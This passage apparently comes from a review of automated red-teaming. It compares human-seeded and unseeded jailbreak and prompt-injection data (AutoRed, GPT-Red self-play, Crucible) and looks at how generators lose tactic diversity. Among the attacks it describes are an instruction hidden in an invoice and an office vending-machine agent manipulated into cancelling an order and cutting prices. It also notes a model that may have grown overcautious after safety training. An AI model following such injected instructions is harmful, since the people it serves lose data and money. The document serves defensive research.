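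The scores are decent evidence that personas widen the range of subjects, but not that human tactics narrow the range of tricks. To test the second claim, a team could give Mistral Large the same personas with and without a list of human tactics, then count the tactics in the finished prompts.

### How AutoRed's prompts performed

AutoRed's Hard prompts worked 81.8% of the time on GPT-4o and 43.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Four human-written collections never exceeded 3.2% on GPT-4o, but they are a weak test of human attackers because they consist mostly of plain harmful requests, which a safety-trained model should refuse. A set of jailbreaks based on manually designed techniques, which Diao and colleagues list among the automated methods, worked 30.5% of the time on GPT-4o, and ReNeLLM reached 74.9%. AutoRed's lead was much larger on Claude, where no other method exceeded 10%.

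Many of the successes may be mild. In one example from the Medium set, a dog owner asks which home remedies could replace antibiotics. Llama Guard 2 judged only about 18% of AutoRed's prompts unsafe when it checked them without answers. Diao and colleagues see this as a sign that the prompts hide their intent well, but some may have had little harmful intent to hide. Human experts who checked 200 items mostly agreed with Llama Guard 2's verdicts on the answers, but they followed Llama Guard's guidelines and gave yes-or-no verdicts, which don't measure severity.

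To see whether the prompts improve safety, the team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 2,000 Medium prompts with refusals and 7,000 general examples.

| Test | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRed Hard | 70.4% | 0.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 44.6% | 19.4% |
| CodeChameleon | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| BeaverTails (plain requests) | 1.6% | 0.1% |

Training almost eliminated successful attacks in AutoRed's own style and cut successful ReNeLLM attacks by a little over half. WildJailbreak's results had the same pattern. Even without human seeds, the model evidently learned to resist one style of attack better than others. The experiment had no comparison model trained on 2,000 seeded prompts, so it can't show whether seeded or unseeded data protects better.

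Like Rainbow Teaming's training set, this one had no harmless prompts that resemble attacks, so the model may have become too cautious. Its score on MT-Bench, which doesn't test for excessive caution, fell from 7.2 to 7.0.

Diao and colleagues also used the Hard prompts as seeds for AutoDAN and CodeChameleon. They write that this consistently raised success rates, but in their results the rates fell in all four comparisons, from 68.7% to 41.1% in the worst case.

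AutoRed also needs a generator that will write attacks. When Diao and colleagues tried Llama 3 8B as the generator, none of its prompts scored 5 or more. They warn that suitable generators may become scarce as safety training improves. A developer with its own models can avoid this problem by training one to write attacks.

### GPT-Red: learning to attack by self-play

In July 2026, OpenAI described a model of this kind in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026). The model's main purpose is prompt injection, in which an attacker gets a model to follow instructions that it should ignore. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in something the model will read while working for somebody else. For example, a dishonest supplier might hide an instruction in an invoice to a restaurant, and the restaurant's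 chatbot might then send the supplier a secret sauce recipe.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an attacker and a defender improve by competing. Each round works roughly as follows:

1. The system picks an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code, along with a defender and a harmful goal.
2. It gives the attacker control of one small part of what the defender will read, such as a single web page or email.
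3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, studies the results and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks give no reward to an attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not reach.
5. The defender carries on with its task. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves the harmful goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its work.
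6. Training adjusts both models towards whatever earned them rewards.

As the defender learns to resist one attack, the attacker has to find another. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red starting from GPT-5.5, with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its recent main models. They call this the largest documented safety training run.

No stage of this process requires a list of human attacks, but GPT-Red still relied on human work. GPT-5.5's training data presumably included many published jailbreaks, and people designed the tasks, the goals and the rules about what an attacker may change.

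Self-play didn't guarantee variety either. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. To broaden the attacks, the team trained the attacker against many defenders with different strengths. In one trial with nine defenders, attacks that beat one often failed against another, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for individual weaknesses. The variety here came from different opponents rather than from different starting points, which is what seeds provide.

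Wallace and colleagues also report that GPT-Red produces diverse attacks even within one task, but they base this on reading examples and give no count of tactics. GPT-Red did find a class of attack that the team believed was new at the time, and outside researchers discovered it independently at about the same time. This discovery is better evidence of invention than any distance between embeddings, though it also shows that people could find the same idea.

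### GPT-Red against human attackers

The team compared GPT-Red with human attackers on scenarios from a public indirect prompt injection challenge held in late 2025. They removed the human-written attack from each scenario and had a model write a replacement, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers when it wrote one attack without testing it, and much better when it could try drafts on the defender first. GPT-Red succeeded most often and beat the human attackers by a wide margin.

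The challenge's organisers had already chosen the setting and the goal, so the comparison tests how well attackers solve a given problem but not whether they would have thought of it. In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it misses.

GPT-Red has also beaten a system outside the laboratory, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item, ordering a new product and offering it far too cheaply, and cancelling another customer's order. Again, people had set the goals and supplied the simulation.

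### Using GPT-Red to harden models

OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally, to look for weaknesses before a model's release and to write attacks for training. Earlier versions helped train OpenAI's models from GPT-5.2 onwards, and GPT-Red itself helped train GPT-5.6. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol fails a direct prompt injection benchmark one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier.

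The GPT-Red paper also reports harder tests, in which Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half, or withheld some datasets and all coding-agent tasks from training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best. Resistance to the class of attack that GPT-Red had discovered rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9%.

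Rainbow Teaming's second search showed that fixed attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, so the team also let GPT-Red attack the finished model in the challenge scenarios. It succeeded less than 4% of the time. This is impressive, though GPT-Red had also supplied the training data.

GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in the challenge dataset, after the team corrected one grading error. This result challenges the case for seeding more than any other, because it suggests that training on machine-made attacks may protect a model against attacks that people write. But people had written these attacks for older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. The model's training also covered a wide range of other safety tasks, and the team didn't train a version without GPT-Red for comparison.

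A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of self-play. Defenders trained against a self-play attacker became more robust than those trained against ordinary prompted models, even when the prompted models could test their draft attacks. None of the defenders trained on human attacks, so the experiment leaves open whether self-play also beats training on data seeded with human attacks.

These results also apply less to jailbreaks than to prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on harmful requests and on attacks spread over several messages. For harmful requests, they also rejected any attack that didn't resemble a plausible user conversation. That rule keeps the training realistic, but it could exclude the odd formats that some human jailbreaks rely on.

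### Why success rates don't measure novelty

Automated attacks also seem to succeed more often than manual ones in a large set of attacks by the public. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) studied Crucible, a website where people try to break AI systems in games, usually by extracting a secret. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. Automated approaches had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual ones.

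These percentages are the share of cases in which a user eventually solved a challenge, however many attempts it took. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual sessions. If every attempt had an independent 1.97% chance of success, a session of 8 attempts would succeed about 15% of the time, and one of 472 would almost always succeed. The larger number of attempts could therefore explain much of the automated sessions' advantage.

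The team's method for identifying automation adds to the problem. Before using more complex methods, it labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual, so somebody who gave up after three tries would normally count as a manual failure. Users who can write an attack program may also be more skilled than the rest.

A person may still have come up with an attack labelled "automated". Of the 347 cases in the automated group, 187 also included manual sessions, and people had to set up the programs used in the rest. The purely automated cases succeeded more often than the mixed ones (76.9% against 63.1%), but users may have mixed methods because a challenge was hard.

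A success rate counts every solved challenge equally, whether the solution came from many small variations or from a different idea. In one published example, a program obtained protected data on its 614th attempt, after trying small variations on a database query. In another challenge, a person succeeded on the 12th attempt by turning the request into a guessing game.

Mulla and colleagues recommend using people to find promising strategies and programs to explore the variations. That is very close to seeding and amplification.

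*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of jailbreak research, found that 20 of 28 earlier studies judged attacks by success rate alone. The review also grades attack methods for diversity, but largely by how many variants they can produce for one harmful goal. More than 100 counts as high, so a method could earn the top grade by rewording one idea many times.

### Human strategies can be repetitive too

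The same review gives some support to the case against seeds. Xu and colleagues conclude that most attack methods still depend on human-designed strategies, and that these often reuse fixed patterns and structures, which makes the prompts easier to detect. The crowdworker who reused one insult template would be a good example.

This conclusion comes from classifying published methods, which often apply one researcher's idea to a whole list of requests, so it doesn't cover the full range of what people try. The chat logs behind WildTeaming contained far more variety than a typical published method, even allowing for the logs' many near-duplicates. A team that seeds its data with a few well-known templates should expect repetition, but could reduce it by collecting tactics from more people.

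Generating attacks without human seeds doesn't reliably produce new tactics. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) reports that a search starting from random text arrived at familiar families of tactics, such as role play. One explanation is that models share a limited number of weaknesses, so any good search will find the same ones. That would support the coverage prediction, because human seeds would already include most of the tactics that work. Another explanation is that researchers tend to sort unfamiliar attacks into categories they already know.

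### What seeds add to a strong search

A developer that can afford something like GPT-Red no longer needs people to supply a large number of attacks, or even effective attacks on a known problem. Human attacks are more useful for revealing problems that the search wasn't set up to consider. GPT-Red is allowed to change one web page or one email because its designers decided that a real attacker could do so. If attackers find a way to split an instruction between an email and a calendar entry, a search limited to one of them can't discover it, however much computation it uses. A single human report of such an attack could prompt the designers to add a new environment, which would be more useful than thousands of variants of the reported attack.

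Developers can also learn from human attacks what people are doing now. Self-play rewards whatever beats the current defenders, which may differ from what users try. If a trick works only occasionally, the attacker model may get too little reward to keep using it, but the trick could still do damage if thousands of people copied it.

Seeds become a restriction when a team treats them as a complete list. A fixed set of requests limits the subjects that attacks cover, and a fixed set of styles limits the search, as Rainbow Teaming's grid did. A team can easily broaden the subjects by taking them from personas while taking its tactics from people. Narrow tactics are harder to fix, and a developer with a strong attacker should probably let it run without examples at least part of the time.

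GPT-Red would be well suited to testing how much human seeds add to automated search. Wallace and colleagues found that it closely follows examples and general guidance about strategy, so a team could run it once with recent human attacks as hints and once without. The team could then train a model on each set of results and pay people to attack both models. If they found the same weaknesses in both, the hints would have added little, but if they found more in the model trained without hints, the human seeds would have supplied something the search missed.

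## What language models do to variety when they write the data

Human seeds are useful only if the generator keeps their tactics in the prompts it writes. WildTeaming's successful attacks contained tactics from far fewer clusters than its random draws should have supplied, so Mixtral may have dropped many of the human tactics when it wrote the prompts. Research on generated text gives several reasons to expect this loss, although most of the experiments used ordinary questions and stories instead of jailbreaks.

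### Why a generator can flatten its seeds

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Familiar phrasings have high probabilities, so they keep coming up. The software usually drops the least likely words before picking. With a common setting, top-p 0.9, it starts with the most likely word and adds the next most likely until their probabilities total at least 90%, then drops the rest.

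Suppose the restaurant's staff ask a generator for new ways to get the sauce recipe out of the chatbot. The first word has a 40% chance of being "Imagine" and a 0.1% chance of being the word that would begin a deliberately wrong recipe. After the software drops the unlikely words, about 44% of the prompts begin with "Imagine" and probably none begin with the wrong recipe. Giving the generator the wrong-recipe trick as a seed makes that opening much more likely, which is why seeding can work. But familiar wording is more probable at every later step too, so a prompt that begins "Imagine an old cook" will probably continue as a story.

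Preference training, in which a reward model trained on people's choices scores the chatbot's answers, may narrow the output further. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models' scores matched people's judgements less well when the answers were about equally good. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, training pushes the chatbot towards that one. Jiang and colleagues did not train a chatbot to test this, but they cite earlier studies that link preference training and similar methods to a loss of variety.

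Most generators also have safety training. If a generator refuses to write a prompt, that prompt never reaches the training set, and if it softens one, the result may stay in the set as an "attack" that contains nothing harmful, as happened in Rapid Response. These losses are unlikely to be equal across tactics. A generator will probably refuse to write a crude threat more often than a polite request that claims to be for research, so these polite research requests would end up overrepresented. Counting refusals per tactic would be an easy way to measure this, and a team that generates data at scale already has the numbers.

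Filters can then remove the unusual attacks that are left. In *SingGuard-NSFA*, a translated prompt must pass three label checks: one in English, one after translation and one by a larger model. If each check wrongly rejected 5% of ordinary attacks and 40% of well-disguised ones, and these mistakes were independent, 86% of the ordinary attacks would survive all three checks but only 22% of the disguised ones would. The real loss is probably smaller, because both checking models belong to the Qwen3.5 family and would tend to reject the same prompts.

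### How similar generated texts are

Jiang and colleagues measured how similar language models' answers are. They took 100 open-ended requests from WildChat, one of the chat logs that WildTeaming mined, and had each of more than 70 models generate 50 answers per request. The requests were ordinary, such as writing a metaphor about time, so the results apply to safety data only by analogy.

For each model and request, the team averaged the embedding similarity between the 50 answers. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs were answers to different requests. A fairer comparison would be with 50 people's answers to the same request.

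Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models wrote 1,250 answers that formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Changing how the model picks words helped only somewhat. The team combined a much higher temperature, which gives unlikely words a better chance, with min-p, a method that drops fewer words when no single word is very likely to come next. The share of cases above 0.8 fell from 79% to about 61%.

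The *Artificial Hivemind* experiment repeated the same request 50 times, which is close to the worst case for variety. WildTeaming gives its generator different tactics each time, and its attacks on the same request had a lower average similarity of 0.722, though the embedding models may not be comparable. *Artificial Hivemind* is therefore a better guide to what happens when a team paraphrases one seed many times, or uses no seeds, than when it combines thousands of mined tactics.

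Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, had 12 models answer the questions in Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 questions with answers written by people. The human answers scored 89 out of 100 for variety of wording, and the models' answers scored about 80. The models' answers were about three times as long, which may explain some of the gap, since long texts contain more repetition. Larger models did not use more varied wording than smaller ones.

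Vocabulary growth allows a fairer comparison because it accounts for the amount of text. In Schaffelder and Gatt's fitted curves, doubling the amount of text increases the number of different words by about 53% for people and by 44% to 49% for models, depending on the model. This small difference compounds when a team turns a few thousand seeds into a hundred thousand prompts. Variety of meaning differed much less, at 0.971 for people and 0.951 for models, probably because people and models answered the same questions.

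### The effective number of tactics

Similarity scores mostly reflect subject and wording, so a team has to count the tactics to find out whether they remain in the data. Even so, a simple count can miss a large loss of variety.

Suppose a team asks a generator for prompts that each use one of ten tactics, and requests each tactic equally often. The generator writes half of the prompts for each tactic as fictional framing and the rest as requested. Fictional framing is itself one of the ten tactics, so it makes up 55% of the output, which is that 50% plus a tenth of the remaining half. Each of the other nine tactics makes up 5%. All ten are still present, so counting the distinct tactics would not reveal the imbalance.

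The effective number of tactics takes their shares into account. If tactic i makes up a share p_i of the output, the effective number is the exponential of the entropy:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr)$$

The effective number is exactly 10 when ten tactics are equally common. In the example, fictional framing contributes 0.55 × 0.598 = 0.329 to the entropy, and the other nine together contribute 0.45 × 2.996 = 1.348. The total is 1.677, and its exponential is about 5.3, so the output is about as varied as if it had used five tactics equally often. If the generator overwrote four prompts in five instead of one in two, the effective number would be 2.4, although a simple count would still be ten.

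The effective number of tactics depends on how finely the team divides them. Splitting fictional framing into stories about cooks, chefs and ship's captains would raise the number without adding a new idea, just as WildTeaming's 5,688 clusters overstate the number of separate tricks. Comparing two datasets is therefore fair only if the team uses the same list of tactics for both.

### Checking the output against the request

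A low effective number reveals that the output is unbalanced but not which tactics the generator lost. For that, the team can extract the tactics again from the finished prompts and compare them with the ones it requested:

1. Store the requested tactics with every prompt.
2. Have a second model, which doesn't receive the request, list the tactics in each finished prompt, using the same definitions as the original extraction.
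3. For each tactic, calculate how often it was still recognisable when the team had requested it.
4. Count the tactics that appeared without a request.
5. Run the same extraction on human attacks whose tactics people have already labelled, to find out how many the second model misses.

In the example, step 3 would give 100% for fictional framing and 50% for each of the others. Step 4 would identify fictional framing as the replacement. Step 5 prevents the team from blaming the generator for the second model's mistakes. If that model finds only 80% of the tactics in human attacks, a recovery rate of 40% in the generated prompts means about half of the requested tactics appear in them. A sample of 100 prompts per tactic is enough to measure each recovery rate to within about ten percentage points.

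Checkervarty (2026) did something similar with safety data in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, using four generators to write conversations for training probes similar to the one in Anthropic's final system. One set of probes had to detect whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The generators' prompts cycled through descriptions of six kinds of conversation, so a set of 600 conversations should have had about 50 positive examples of each kind.

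A language model then sorted the finished conversations into the six kinds, without relying on what the generator had been told to write. Two separate passes agreed on 90% to 99% of the conversations in each set, and a manual check of 180 conversations found no errors. But for one kind, in which a reply either answers plainly or exaggerates what a text says, the model found only one to eight positive examples.

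Either the generators had mostly failed to write that kind, or the sorting model had put those examples under another kind. The second explanation is plausible because a plain, accurate answer about a text also fits the kind in which the reply has to follow a source. The re-extraction check has the same weakness when tactics overlap, as role play and fictional framing do. A person should read some of the mismatches before the team changes its generator.

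### When lost variety makes training worse

Losing some tactics from the data matters only if training on the others doesn't make up for the loss. Checkervarty tested a version of this with three kinds of monitor, for detecting high-stakes situations, replies harmful to a person, and replies that follow instructions. Each monitor had to work on four to six kinds of conversation. The table shows how many generated examples of one kind of conversation a probe needed to achieve half of its improvement on that kind, and how much of the improvement remained when the training set contained no examples of it.

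| Monitor | Examples needed, same kind only | Examples needed, mixed kinds | Improvement kept without that kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 7 | 8 | 95% |
| Harmful replies | 7 | 18 | 90% |
| Following instructions | 11 | 117 | 67% |

Each kind was about equally easy to learn from its own examples, but the monitors differed in how much a probe could learn about one kind from examples of the others. For the high-stakes monitor, medical notes were nearly as useful as chatbot conversations for learning to recognise danger in either. For the instruction-following monitor, a probe learned little about replies that contradict a source from examples of unjustified refusals. Checkervarty concludes that coverage rather than difficulty determines how much data a probe needs.

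Of the recent studies, this one is the closest to safety training data, but its categories are types of conversation, not jailbreak tactics. If tactics behave like high-stakes situations, the coverage prediction is right and it matters little if the generator omits a few. But if they behave like instruction following, every omitted tactic leaves a gap. Sangfor's guardrail seems closer to the second case, since updates on other techniques barely helped it recognise requests written as equations.

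A team could measure this for its own tactics. Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind and tested it on the others, scoring it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For K kinds and an average transfer score of T, a mixed set needs roughly this many times as many examples as a single kind:

$$\hat{R} = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

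With ten tactics, the multiplier is about 1.4 for the high-stakes monitor, whose transfer score (T) is 0.98, and 4.6 for the instruction monitor, whose score is 0.80. If training on one tactic did not help at all with the others, T would be 0.5 and the multiplier would be 10. The rule is rough, and its estimate was within a factor of two for 12 of 14 test sets when Checkervarty used real examples, and for 8 of 13 with generated ones.

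The same study also gives some evidence that generated examples vary less than real ones within a single kind. Probes trained on real examples of the kind they were tested on reached a median AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Probes trained on generated examples levelled off at 0.84 for following instructions and about 0.95 for the other two monitors. Adding more examples of the same kind didn't close the gap, and changing the generator's instructions helped more. When Claude Opus 5 read the test examples and wrote five different sets of instructions, the results for one kind varied by 0.23. But the real training examples came from the same sources as the test examples, so the probes trained on them may have benefited from a familiar style as well as from details the generators left out.

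Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, varied the diversity of the training data directly, though only for answering questions about long texts and completing short stories. They made the question set less diverse by replacing some generated questions with paraphrases of others, and the stories less diverse by giving the generator fewer topics. They kept the number of examples the same and fine-tuned models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters.

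Models trained on more diverse sets generally predicted real answers better. This suggests that paraphrases are a poor substitute for different examples. That fits Peng and colleagues' results only if most of the benefit in Rapid Response came from new harmful requests. But models trained on generated data always did worse than those trained on real data, even when the generated stories had more varied wording than the real ones.

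Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in distribution. They measured a distance from the real data of 2.5 to 3.0 for the generated stories and about 0.01 for the questions. A generator can evidently produce plenty of variety that doesn't match the variety in human writing. For jailbreaks, the training set would then be full of unusual attacks that nobody tries.

### Several generators

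If one model has narrow habits, using several is an obvious remedy. *SingGuard-NSFA* used 74, the most of any pipeline here, in two rounds. For the second round, the team took at most one successful first-round prompt per model for each risk and gave these prompts to all 74 models as examples to build on. The second-round seeds were therefore written by models, not people. The team then kept about 1,000 prompts per risk, or 13 or 14 from each model.

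The second round nearly doubled the training data for user queries, from about 485,000 examples to 935,000, but raised the F1 score by only 0.2 to 0.4 points on the project's own test of queries. On a test built from five public collections of attacks on AI agents, the gain was 0.1 to 1.1 points. Reusing model output as seeds therefore added little, though a guardrail that already scores above 94 has little room to improve. The published experiments don't test whether fewer than 74 generators would have been enough.

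The largest SingGuard-NSFA model caught 97.6% of the risky prompts in the public collections, nearly the same share as in its own test, so there is no sign that it missed attacks because other people had written them. But seven models voted on the labels for both tests, and the team discarded prompts without a clear majority. Two of the seven had also filtered the training data. The strangest attacks may therefore be missing from both the tests and the training set.

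Schaffelder and Gatt more directly compared how well models resist jailbreaks when their training data comes from one source or from four. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on answers to the Dolly questions, written either by one Llama model or by four models from different developers. They then attacked the fine-tuned models with 1,120 prompts that combined 40 harmful requests with 28 popular jailbreak templates. The training data was ordinary questions and answers, not safety data. The table gives the share of seriously harmful answers from the 70-billion-parameter model.

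| Models that wrote the training answers | One source | Four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 64.1% | 39.6% |
| Medium | 21.9% | 28.8% |
| Large | 30.1% | 50.8% |

Before this fine-tuning, the figure was 14.1%, so all six versions became less safe. Using four small sources instead of one limited the damage, but using four large sources made it much worse. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models differ in how they handle safety, and that mixing them gives the trained model conflicting signals. They caution that their experiment can't separate the effect of diversity from that of other differences between the sources. The single source was always a Llama model, like the model they trained, so some of the effect may come from training on a related model's output.

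Using four sources did make the trained models better at predicting human text, so variety and safety didn't go together. For safety data, it is probably best to vary the prompts but keep the answers consistent. WildJailbreak does roughly this, using two generators for the adversarial prompts and one model for all the refusals.

Checkervarty's results with combined generators were also mixed. Adding data from more generators steadily improved the monitor for high-stakes situations, from 0.838 with one generator to 0.939 with all four, but made almost no difference to the monitor for harmful replies. For following instructions, the combined data did worse than Llama 3.3 70B's data alone on four of the six kinds of instructions. The combined sets were larger, so the improvement for high-stakes situations may come partly from having more examples.

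No generator was best for everything. For following instructions, data from DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the best when there were 590 examples, but it was worse than Llama's when there were 80. Llama's data was the worst for harmful replies. Peng and colleagues found that a stronger generator didn't reliably produce better variants, so it makes sense to choose generators by testing them on the tactics to be used.

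Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models with similar training may not add real variety, and their similarity scores support this. A generator trained differently could help more. Schaffelder and Gatt cite research in which base models, those without preference or safety training, did well on creative tasks. A base model would also refuse less often but follow instructions less reliably, so a team would have to check more carefully that the requested tactics appear.

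### Sampling rare tactics more often

A generator that receives only common tactics can't preserve the rare ones. If WildJailbreak had sampled from every cluster instead of only the 500 most frequent, each cluster would have appeared about 65 times instead of 745. Checkervarty's probes needed only 7 to 17 examples of a kind to get half of their improvement, so 65 might be plenty. A language model may need more examples than a probe, and many of the smallest clusters are probably labelling mistakes, but it seems that WildJailbreak could have included many more tactics with little downside.

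Requesting rare tactics more often helps little if the generator replaces them with a common one. In the example with ten tactics, even if the team stopped requesting fictional framing, it would still make up half of the output, and the effective number of tactics would rise only from 5.3 to 6.

Balancing the output works better. Of 1,000 prompts in the original example, 550 use fictional framing and 50 use each of the other tactics. Keeping 50 prompts for each tactic restores the effective number of tactics to 10, but the team discards half of what it generated. If a tactic almost never appears in the output, balancing isn't enough, and a person may have to write the examples.

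None of the projects covered here has compared training on frequent tactics with training on a balanced set of the same size. The argument for sampling rare tactics more often therefore relies on arithmetic and results from related fields.

### Keeping the human originals

The simplest way to preserve what people wrote is to put it in the training set. Zhu and colleagues found that when they kept the total size fixed, replacing even 10% of the real examples with generated ones made the model slightly worse at predicting real text. When they instead added generated questions to about 2,200 real ones, the model improved, although a 1-billion-parameter model began to get worse once generated data made up about 80% of the total. When they added generated stories to 2,000 real ones, the models got worse as the share of generated stories grew.

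A safety team nearly always has a few human attacks and needs many more. The results for questions support adding generated prompts to the originals instead of replacing them. However, Zhu and colleagues measured how well a model predicts real text, which penalises any difference in style. A model that has to refuse jailbreaks doesn't need to predict how people word them, so generated data may do less harm in safety training than in these experiments.

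WildGuard offers more direct support, since it did much worse on real users' prompts when trained without its small share of real ones. If WildJailbreak had included the 16,854 human prompts from which WildTeaming mined its tactics, they would have made up about 17% of its adversarial harmful data. A team would first have to remove personal information and prompts that contain no tactic, but this is little work compared with generating the rest. Repeating the human prompts many times is unlikely to help, because the guard in Rapid Response learned much less from repeated copies than from variants.

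After Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the human-written answers in the Dolly dataset, it gave seriously harmful answers to 47.2% of plain harmful requests, up from 1.3%. Fine-tuning on answers written by models raised the rate to only 2% to 4%. The researchers suggest that the human style differed so much from the model's own that learning it erased much of the safety training. A team that keeps human jailbreaks should therefore still pair them with refusals in the model's own style.
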